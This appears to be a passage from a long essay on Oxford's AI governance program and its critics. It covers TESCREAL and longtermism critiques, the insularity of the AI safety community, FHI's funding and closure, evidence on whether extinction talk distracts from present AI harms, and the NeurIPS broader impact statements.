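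Some of the worst examples came from FHI. In January 2023 Bostrom apologized for a racist email he wrote in the 1990s, but Crary considers the apology itself racist. Bostrom later reported that an Oxford investigation had cleared him of being a racist and accepted the apology as sincere. Crary also cites the 2013 doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, whom she describes as an FHI research fellow. Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more for humanity's future than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries are more innovative and productive. He has since added a note saying that lives in rich countries are not intrinsically more valuable and that public health should generally put worse-off countries first.

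These cases are damaging to the people concerned, but critics picked them for that reason. To show that prejudice is pervasive in the whole movement, Gebru and Torres would need more systematic evidence, such as a survey comparing its members with other academics and engineers.

Their causal claim is more plausible, up to a point. Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that profit is at most half the reason AI companies do what they do, and that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took the goal of AGI from this movement. FHI certainly had contact with DeepMind. According to Sandberg, Demis Hassabis spoke at an FHI conference in January 2011, when he was head of the brand-new DeepMind, and FHI circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* there. But Torres also thinks that almost nobody would be discussing AGI now without these ideologies,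 which is doubtful because computer scientists have wanted to build a machine with general intelligence since the 1950s.

The argument about testing is the best of the five, and it doesn't depend on eugenics. Engineers can test a diagnostic tool on the disease it is meant to detect, but they cannot list everything people will ask a general-purpose model to do. They can still test for particular dangers, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) counts this kind of evaluation among the main activities of AI safety. So testing a general system is harder and less complete than testing a narrow one. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that safety is impossible.

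#### Brennan's reply

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the label “TESCREAL” is useful for outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, and Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths, but both assume that human minds are nothing special and that AI will largely decide the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in liberal democracy would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

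Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the ideas as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle the galaxy. The criticism is partly unfair, because Torres had told Hendrix that many employees of AI companies reject these visions or don't know how close they are to them. But later in the same conversation Torres said that even the most extreme "doomers" want AGI as soon as possible, which is the kind of generalization Brennan objects to.

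Brennan also defends longtermists against the charge that they would sacrifice living people for a distant paradise. Moral philosophers of every kind discuss repugnant thought experiments, and longtermists mostly look for reasons not to act on them. Brennan admits that longtermists struggle to give a principled account of where they stop. Concern for future people is also less unusual than it sounds, since much of the case for preventing climate change depends on people not yet born.

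The governance program was connected to all this more through its host and main funder than through its own doctrine. Dafoe did not argue for building AGI, but Gebru and Torres could still object that an agenda that takes the transition to advanced AI for granted helps make AGI look inevitable.

### Does the 2018 agenda need longtermism?

Most of Oxford's AI governance research does not depend on longtermist premises. Totalitarian rule and a war between great powers would be disasters for people alive today, as would human extinction within their lifetimes. With about eight billion people in the world, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Governments spend heavily to prevent much smaller losses. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected loss would be eight deaths, and only the value of future generations could make the risk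 a global priority.

Longtermism matters most to people who think the danger from AI is far off or extremely unlikely, and Brennan says that people who work on AI risk typically don't think it is either. Most of them expect very powerful AI long before 2100. Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts. Someone who believes that AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change.

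This is mostly right, but Brennan overstates it by adding that philosophy is hardly relevant. Two people could agree that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction and still disagree about how much to give up to prevent it. Someone who counts trillions of future lives would accept almost any sacrifice, while someone who counts only living people would weigh the 80 million expected deaths against the harm that prevention would do.

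That difference matters for the most drastic part of Dafoe's agenda, the surveillance of AI projects. Without longtermism, the case for it is weaker, while his worry about totalitarian capture stays the same. Crary fears that longtermist calculations could justify nearly anything, and cites Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as an example of a longtermist considering extreme measures. Bostrom suggests that at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be devastated without the right kind of global coordination. GovAI listed that article among its own publications, so this part of her criticism comes closest to the program.

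One of Dafoe's four risks is that competition slowly erodes what people care about. The case for prioritizing this risk depends more on concern for future generations than the case for the other three does. The erosion may happen without any single generation suffering a catastrophe, so people who give little weight to their distant descendants have less reason to put it near the top of a research agenda.

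### Whose idea of a catastrophe?

The slow loss of values also raises the question of whose values count. FHI's definition of existential risk always covered more than extinction. Sandberg credits Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt with tying the concept to the expected value of the future, so a catastrophe is anything that destroys most of that value. People who disagree about what would make the future good will therefore disagree about what counts as a catastrophe.

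In the interview with Hendrix, Torres said that many longtermists would regard it as a catastrophe if humans stayed as they are, because they would never become the superior beings of the future. These longtermists also count such descendants as part of "humanity", so our own species could disappear without "human extinction" having occurred. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, went further and said that for such people existential risk means "humans continuing to exist". Metcalf's remark caricatures people who spent years working on pandemics and nuclear war, but Torres is right that the definition of existential risk contains a contested moral view.

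Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had made a more careful version of this argument in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Both were insiders. Cremer worked at FHI and Kemp at its sister institute in Cambridge, and Kemp had also co-written *Fragmentation and the Future* with a member of Dafoe's group. *Democratising Risk* criticizes the study of existential risk, not the governance program.

Cremer and Kemp call the field's most influential approach "techno-utopian". They think it rests on transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Few people hold all three views, so a small and unrepresentative group was defining the risks for everybody else. They also accuse the field of using vague definitions, neglecting what other disciplines know about assessing risk, and recommending remedies that could themselves be dangerous. They propose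 studying how humanity might die out separately from how bad that would be, involving a wider range of people, and making decisions about risk more democratic.

Their proposal to separate the two questions is sound, but it does little to undermine Dafoe's agenda, because nearly everyone agrees that nuclear war and permanent tyranny are terrible. The demand for democracy is harder to satisfy. A vote can settle how much surveillance people will accept to prevent an AI system from escaping its developers' control, but not how likely such an escape is. Dafoe's group surveyed the American public about AI, but answering a survey gives people no say in the decision, and the group's central questions still came from a few researchers and their funders.

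Cremer later wrote on the EA Forum that she and her co-author had lost friends and collaborators in arguments over whether to publish their paper, partly because people feared that effective altruist funders would stop supporting them or their institutions. Such fear can be enough to silence researchers even if no funder would have withdrawn support.

### How the AI safety community produces knowledge

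Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the wider community from outside in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is a group's way of deciding what counts as knowledge. They examined four areas in which AI safety researchers develop and spread their ideas. The Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025) lists these as career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research on AI safety, and prize competitions. They did not study the governance program specifically.

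In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to effective altruist causes through the FTX Future Fund, and Ahmed's project began with the question of what such wealth would do for an already close-knit community. She told Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the team started by looking at whom the fund supported. Many members of the community had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some philosophy or physics. They had often read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*. They posted research on web forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it because everyone felt the matter was urgent.

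Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk, have merged into a single epistemic community whose activities reinforce each other. In a hypothetical case, a student might read a forecast on a forum, choose a career because of it, and then produce research that supports the next forecast. Members bring their assumptions into the companies, universities and policy organizations they join.

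Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors had used FTX grants to get out of a semester's teaching and thought of the money as an ordinary grant. She also said that people on the forums had advised each other to play down their connection to effective altruism, whereas scientists who take tobacco industry money have to disclose it.

Economists also have a common reading list, prizes and career advice, so these are not unusual. The lack of outside criticism is more worrying, because a mistake can spread through a whole community before anyone with different assumptions sees it. But studying how people came to believe something does not show whether it is true. Members of a closed community may be right, and on the speed of AI progress this one was closer to right than most of the academics who ignored it. Sandberg recalls that FHI was unusual in its early years for thinking that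 AI could transform the world in the not-too-distant future.

The special issue of *First Monday* that published both Ahmed's study and the paper by Gebru and Torres was itself somewhat insular. In *Introduction for the special issue of “Ideologies of AI”*, its editors, Burrell and Metcalf (2024), argue that computer science publications discourage authors from naming the power of the AI industry. They told Hendrix that they had therefore gathered papers that were struggling to find a publisher, and that contributors had reviewed each other's work in a deliberately supportive way. Earlier reviewers had complained that some of the papers generalized too much about people. Those reviewers may have been wrong, but sympathetic colleagues are less likely to catch such a fault, a concern that also applies to AI safety.

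#### Does this describe the Oxford program?

The objection that the group was insular is only partly right. *What Is AI Safety?* cites Dafoe's 2018 agenda as an example of AI safety research that deals with governance, so others see his work as part of the field. The agenda and most of the group's long reports were institute publications that no journal had reviewed, and the group also wrote for the EA Forum's readers. But it sent much of its other work to journals and conferences, where outsiders could reject it. It also did well on disclosure, since Dafoe was candid about his audience and Open Philanthropy published its grants.

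FHI fits the description better. Its researchers started the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, and Sandberg writes that it became the seed of LessWrong, one of the community's main forums. He also writes with pride about "field-building", which he describes as persuading others that a topic deserves study, showing that progress is possible, founding organizations and directing money toward them. Ahmed and her colleagues describe much the same activities with suspicion, and they differ from Sandberg on whether the topic deserved the effort.

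Later critics have criticized the wider AI safety movement for similar reasons. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* observes that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, and may have left behind some of academia's strengths along with its baggage. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a narrow, technical community sounded the alarm before building a coalition broad enough to turn public anger into politics.

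### One funder and a hostile faculty

FHI's income changed greatly after *Superintelligence*. By Sandberg's figures, it received a little over £4 million from 2005 to 2016, with 60% coming from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the insurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy's two grants in 2017 and 2018 were together worth up to £14.9 million, more than three times that total.

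In the early years, FHI's researchers had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills and to look respectable to other academics. Later funding freed them from this pressure. Sandberg describes it as generous and unrestricted, from a foundation that shared FHI's mission. Such a funder has no need to interfere, because it has already chosen people who agree with it. The risk is that nobody pays for the opposite view. The governance program faced this risk too, but to a lesser degree, because it also had backers outside effective altruism.

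FHI used its freedom to give little weight to credentials, mainstream acceptance or organizational politics. It hired people on two- or three-year contracts and offered extensions to only about 30% of them. Sandberg presents this as a way to take chances on unusual people and keep those who loved the work. It could also have filtered out people who doubted the work was worthwhile, which Cremer and Kemp would have feared. Sandberg, however, blames the university's insistence on conventional academic backgrounds for practically blocking FHI, in some cases, from hiring people from under-represented groups.

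Sandberg acknowledges that FHI did not invest enough in university politics to keep a stable relationship with the philosophy faculty. He also says it made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take its messages, and that it kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. But he puts most of the blame on bureaucracy. After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account, and an administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford" equal to that number of emails. The faculty froze fundraising and hiring in 2020, and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

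When FHI closed in April 2024, the Guardian quoted Bostrom's phrase "death by bureaucracy" but also recalled his racist email and the scandals around effective altruism, including Bankman-Fried's fraud. A later Observer headline used Torres's phrase "eugenics on steroids".

The dates support Sandberg's account of how the conflict began. The hiring freeze came more than two years before Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in November 2022 and before Bostrom's email became public, so neither scandal can have caused it. But both scandals came before the faculty decided not to renew the contracts, and they may have made that decision easier. Sandberg reports what the faculty decided but not why, so his account cannot rule this out. Dafoe's group had left in 2021, after the freeze but before the scandals.

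## Did the focus on extreme risks draw attention away from present harms?

One of the most popular complaints about work on AI catastrophe is that it distracts people from the damage AI already does. People can make this complaint without having an opinion about longtermism or FHI's hiring.

The complaint combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that Dafoe's group neglected present harms in its own research, which can be checked fairly well against its publication lists. The second is that talk of extreme risks drew other people's attention, money or regulation away from present harms. The group could have neglected present harms without distracting anyone else from them.

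### How much of the program's work was about present harms?

The annual reports of GovAI for 2018, 2019 and 2020 list 60 pieces of the group's own work, from journal articles and technical reports to op-eds, syllabi and podcast interviews. Eight of them appear in two years' lists, some under a new title, which leaves 52 different works. (GovAI separately listed 16 publications by its affiliates, and the count below leaves these out.)

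The count is based on titles and GovAI's own short descriptions. A work counts as "mainly" about present harms if its subject is damage that technology already in use was causing, or a way to prevent such damage. It counts as "partly" about them if such damage, or the ethics of current AI research, is one of several topics it covers.

| Year first listed | Mainly | Partly | Not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
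| 2018 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2019 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 19 |
| 2020 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 23 |
| All years | 4 | 8 | 40 | 52 |

The first claim is largely true. About three-quarters of the works did not address present harms, although the share that addressed them rose from zero in 2018 to 30% in 2020.

The only work in the "mainly" column for 2019 is Baobao Zhang's *Public Opinion Lessons for AI Regulation*, which GovAI describes as a set of case studies on police face recognition, social media algorithms and autonomous weapons. The three from 2020 are about privacy. One is a paper on how to analyze sensitive data without exposing it, and another is a Washington Post op-ed on contact tracing apps. In the third, *The Case for Privacy Optimism*, Garfinkel argues that people have gained privacy from their families and neighbors, and that this may make up for the privacy they have lost to institutions. None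 of the 52 works is mainly about discrimination or the exploitation of workers. The only title about fairness, *Neither Private Nor Fair*, is on GovAI's separate list of work by affiliates.

Some of these decisions are debatable. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is in the "not" column because GovAI describes its subject as potential threats, but some of those threats were close at hand. Five of the 40 works in that column are not about AI governance, and without them about a quarter of the works dealt with present harms. The count also gives an op-ed the same weight as a doctoral thesis.

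The 2018 agenda also goes in the "not" column because GovAI's description of it mentions no particular harm. Dafoe did discuss inequality, surveillance and job loss, which were real problems in 2018, but mainly as sources of extreme risk. The agenda contains little about wrongful arrests caused by face recognition errors.

Leaving discrimination out of the agenda was not necessarily a fault, since a group with nine researchers has to specialize and other people were already studying it. But the omission is harder to excuse because GovAI called the agenda "the most comprehensive attempt to date" to introduce researchers to the important problems in the field.

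### The distraction argument

The second claim is older than the Oxford program. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace it to a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the wonderful stories in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to talk about, but don't make it the greatest risk. The expert was commenting on Bostrom, who was FHI's director, and not on Dafoe's group.

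The argument became a public controversy in 2023. That May, hundreds of AI executives and researchers signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who runs the Signal Foundation, replied in an interview published by Malay Mail (2023) that such predictions overshadowed harms researchers had documented for years, such as racial bias in face recognition. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized—it’s worse than that*, reports that Whittaker saw an attempt to divert the world's attention to threats that might never arrive. Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing, said that a science-fiction story was distracting people from problems they could start on right away. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, also wanted attention on present problems.

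*Nature*'s editors took the same side in a June 2023 editorial, comparing warnings of doom to "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*).

It isn't obvious why one worry should crowd out another, since people who hear about one danger of AI might become more alert to the rest. The critics give four reasons:

- Attention is scarce. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, argue that people and institutions can attend to only so much, and that they take cues from each other about what deserves attention.
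- Extinction outranks everything else. This is the main point of Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They object to the same longtermist calculation as Crary, in which even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction can outweigh any present injustice.
- Companies benefit. Nature's editors thought that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry.
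- The wrong people set the agenda. The editors also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion of risk and excluded other perspectives.

The second reason is the most important, because it would still apply if attention were unlimited and everyone had good motives. The third is the weakest, because technology companies have used the distraction argument themselves. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was skeptical of futuristic predictions. Meyer observes that even Andreessen agreed with many critics of Big Tech that fears of extinction were unscientific. A company that wants to avoid regulation can therefore use arguments from either side.

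None of these critics wrote about the Oxford program, which had left the university two years before the controversy. Loi and colleagues criticize longtermism and effective altruism, and name MacAskill, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. But they also cite *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* as an example of research that polls experts for personal judgments about unprecedented events. Hoes and Gilardi cite the same survey for its finding that the median machine learning researcher saw a 5% chance of human-level AI leading to an outcome such as human extinction. Dafoe co-wrote the survey, so the program helped supply one of the best-known numbers in the debate.

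### A test on the public

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ only in content. All participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

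If the distraction argument is right about the public, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower. The table shows how their ratings changed. The last column is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It is adjusted upward because the researchers tested many hypotheses (they had registered 69 in advance). Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

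| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

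In February and June, participants who read headlines about extinction raised their rating of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they did not generally become less worried about immediate harms, and in February they became slightly more worried. Participants in every group of the June experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

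The exception is the fall in perceived impact in May, which the critics would have predicted and which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in June. The June figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so they are hard to reconcile with a fall as large as May's. However, June did not exactly repeat May, because participants rated every statement rather than one chosen at random from each category.

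This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about the critics' main worry. The participants read five headlines once, while the public debate went on for years. They could also rate every risk highly, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for one more hearing has to choose a subject. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but they tested the distraction argument using the ratings. And a survey of the public does not measure what legislators or funders do.

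The title of their article therefore overstates the evidence. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), also concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

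More recent public opinion research suggests that warning of extinction is not a very effective way to get attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They think extinction warnings have failed to mobilize people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. If they are right, critics have less reason to fear that these warnings distract the public. But campaigners who still warn of extinction may be wasting effort that could go into messages about present harms.

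### Did laws and money follow?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), is the most thorough examination of the argument as it applies to institutions. They are not fully independent of the Oxford program, since Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which had funded the program, and Carina Prunkl had been a GovAI affiliate.

They break the argument into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: hype and investment increase, executives dominate policy discussions and ask to regulate themselves, companies steer public discussion toward the future, and politicians write laws for future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

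Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this growth better than warnings about extreme risks do, since it both attracted investors and frightened people. They also point out that executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and that tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks, not exaggerating them.

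Their evidence about companies is weaker. They mention that Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This shows that Google cares about public embarrassment, but a company can fix an embarrassing product and still lobby against rules on bias.

Those who deny that extreme risks drew attention away from present harms are more convincing about government policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses, although officials wrote it when fear of human extinction from AI was at its height. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. He argued, among other things, that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous.

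The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organizers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. That is a reasonable division of labor if those bodies do so, but the summit still spent most of the ministers' time on future risks.

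A House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* notes with approval that policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the 2025 summit in Paris. So any distraction at the summits may have been short-lived.

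Swoboda and colleagues also rely on evidence from late 2023 about grants and Google searches. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Gebru's institute, DAIR, received $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in 2023. That November ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a timeline. These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slow decline, since foundations often take many months to decide on a grant.

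The search data are harder to interpret. In a simple statistical model of searches since January 2022, more interest in existential risk was associated with more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype, but with less interest in copyright and slightly less in "AI ethics". Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The model controls for general interest in AI but assumes that nothing else affects both kinds of search, which is unlikely given how much happened in 2023.

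Swoboda and colleagues reasonably conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but most of their evidence can't rule it out. They show that attention to present harms held steady or grew, whereas critics claim it would have been greater if nobody had mentioned extinction. Interest in almost everything to do with AI increased after ChatGPT, so attention to present harms could have grown even if talk of extinction drew some of it away. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar legislatures or foundations, some of which heard much more about extinction than others.

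Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has spent $336 million on AI safety research, far more than the Ford grants. But such spending diverts money from present harms only if the donor would otherwise have spent it on them. An effective altruist who lost interest in AI risk would more likely have given to pandemic prevention or global health than to a campaign against biased software. A government ministry with a budget for AI, by contrast, might well have spent it on enforcing discrimination law.

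Talented people are also scarce, and the Oxford program could have affected what they worked on. GovAI received more than 250 applications for its first fellowship in 2019 and accepted five people. Some of the applicants might otherwise have studied algorithmic discrimination or labor conditions. Others would have gone into a different field, and a few probably discovered present harms through their interest in extreme ones. Without knowing what they would have done instead, it is impossible to say whether work on present harms lost or gained researchers.

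### Do both kinds of harm need the same safeguards?

Many people reply to the distraction argument that nobody has to choose between addressing present harms and extreme risks. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that solving AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Price says that responsible regulation has to deal with both short-term and long-term risks, and that ignoring either would be like tying one hand behind our back. If a law requires developers to test their systems, admit outside auditors and pay for the damage they cause, it will help with both a biased hiring tool and a model that could design a pathogen.

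*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI systems can also make other existential risks worse, without any superintelligence. A society that AI has already made more divided and less well informed, for example, would probably handle a nuclear crisis badly.

Some critics accept the overlap but argue that present harms should be addressed first. In a statement on the British summit, civil society groups called action on existing harms the "critical groundwork" for dealing with later risks, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*. They wanted governments to start by enforcing existing laws.

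Measures against extreme risks and measures against present harms overlap only partly. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to keep a powerful system under control. A rule that applies only to the largest models would not cover a small face recognition program, even if it caused many wrongful arrests. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists such arrests among the existing dangers of AI, along with discrimination in housing and deepfake pornography. When a measure would address only one kind of problem, regulators have to decide which comes first.

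In response to this reply, Loi and colleagues agree that work on present and future harms could in theory inform each other, but they think this fails once one side considers existential risk categorically more important. They argue that longtermists who multiply small probabilities by endless future generations will give way only when they lose nothing by it. They also object that such calculations leave out rights, which in their view limit what anyone may do for the sake of a greater total.

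This is a strong answer to longtermists who reason that way, but a weaker one to people who reach similar priorities for other reasons. Price's argument considers only the eight billion people alive now. He argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and he suggests this rate as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. Anyone dismissing the danger would have to be extremely confident that the true risk is lower, and he doubts that Nature's editors had the expertise to justify such confidence.

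Loi and colleagues would reply that the probabilities are guesses. Price admits that they are imprecise and contested, but says that this is normal in risk management and that decision-makers have nothing better. He seems right, because uncertainty about a risk is a poor reason to treat it as zero. But his principle is about which risks to take seriously and leaves open how to divide a budget among them. A regulator could accept it and still spend most of its budget on present harms, where it is easier to tell whether a policy works.

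Dafoe's agenda mostly doesn't depend on longtermism, so Loi and colleagues' answer applies only partly to the Oxford program. They also complain that longtermists neglect slower routes to disaster, in which human rights abuses weaken democracy and weak democracies then fail to cooperate against a common threat. The Oxford program did consider such routes. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in *Thinking about Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that existing political, social and economic structures are important causes of the risks from AI, even of some that look like simple accidents. But their argument gives researchers a reason to study an injustice only when it might contribute to something larger, while an AI ethics researcher would care about a wrongful arrest just as much if it led to nothing else.

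## Where did the program and AI ethics researchers work on the same problems?

In 2020, when a leading AI conference began requiring authors to describe how their work might affect society, members of the Oxford program and AI ethics researchers worked on the same problem without agreeing on why it mattered. Around the same time, six scholars, most of them at Cambridge, argued that the line between near-term and long-term concerns about AI was partly artificial.

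### The NeurIPS rule and the Oxford guide

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the main places where machine learning researchers publish. In 2020 its organizers required every submission to include a section on the work's broader impact, covering its benefits and possible harms. Researchers submitting very theoretical work could write that the section was not applicable. It did not count toward the page limit, and a weak one was not enough to get a paper rejected.

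The idea came from outside Oxford. In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and his colleagues proposed that peer reviewers should expect authors to discuss negative consequences as well as positive ones (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022, *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*).

The program helped authors comply. Carolyn Ashurst, Dafoe and five colleagues published a guide to writing the statements, and NeurIPS recommended it to authors alongside Hecht's own advice, according to *More than 10k scientific papers were retracted in 2023*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. GovAI counted more than 14,000 views of the guide in 2020, when authors submitted about 12,000 abstracts. Most papers have several authors and some people will have opened the page twice, so many authors probably never saw it. But probably few of the program's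 other publications reached as many engineers.

The guide includes sample statements written for older NeurIPS papers. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) describes the guide's "impact stack", which has general theory at the bottom and finished applications near the top. A researcher with an abstract result can use the stack to ask what other people would have to build before the result affected anyone. ACM IUI, a conference on user interfaces, was still recommending the guide in 2024.

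### What the program expected from the rule

Dafoe and his colleagues also asked whether the rule was a good idea. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst et al., 2021) compared it with older ways of overseeing research. Carina Prunkl was a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and a GovAI affiliate. Four of her five co-authors, including Dafoe, gave FHI as their affiliation, and the fifth, Helena Webb, worked in Oxford's computer science department. The article appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and so went through journal peer review, which the 2018 agenda did not.

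University ethics boards review projects before they start, but mainly to protect participants. Funders also ask early, and about effects on society as a whole, but they mostly invite applicants to describe benefits. NeurIPS asked about harms to anyone, including harms from later applications, but it asked late, when authors had already done the research and were writing the paper.

Prunkl and colleagues cited as a warning an earlier experiment in Britain, in which nanoscience researchers had to list the risks of their projects when they applied for a grant. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some said afterwards that they had felt unqualified for the task. The applicants who dealt with larger effects had brought in specialists from other fields.

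A second precedent was a 2015 study in which computer scientists measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge or consent. After a long debate, a conference committee published the paper with an attached statement about the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues concluded that a committee can do little when its community hasn't agreed on what is acceptable.

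They hoped that impact statements would help people anticipate and address harms sooner, make researchers more reflective, and show where the field agreed or disagreed about risks. They also feared that the statements would be shallow or biased, would falsely reassure readers, and would make ethics look like a formality. They recommended clearer instructions, outside experts, prizes for good statements, and some protection for researchers who disclose risks their employers would prefer not to mention. They thought NeurIPS should keep the rule only if its benefits proved greater than its drawbacks.

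### A workshop with Gebru and Raji

The closest collaboration was a workshop at the conference that December. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) presented the new rule as part of "a larger reckoning with the role of AI in perpetuating injustice". This is the language of AI ethics, and it differs greatly from that of Dafoe's 2018 agenda. Ashurst's four co-organizers included Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for his work on AI safety. GovAI listed the event among the workshops it had helped to organize.

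Raji joined a discussion of harms from AI research and chaired another on predictive policing, where panelists considered whether researchers should work on it at all. Timnit Gebru spoke on a panel about anticipating and reducing risks. Jacob Metcalf was also a speaker, and he later edited the special issue that published Gebru and Torres's attack on longtermism.

Gebru's place on a panel is weak evidence of agreement. Raji's role is stronger evidence, because organizing a workshop together takes months. Raji later complained that talk of extinction was a distraction, but she could work with Oxford researchers on what scientists owe the public without sharing FHI's view of the future.

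### What authors wrote in their statements

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. They were not neutral, since Ashurst had co-written the guide and another author, Alexis Carlier, worked at FHI. But they published their data, and their results were unfavorable to the rule.

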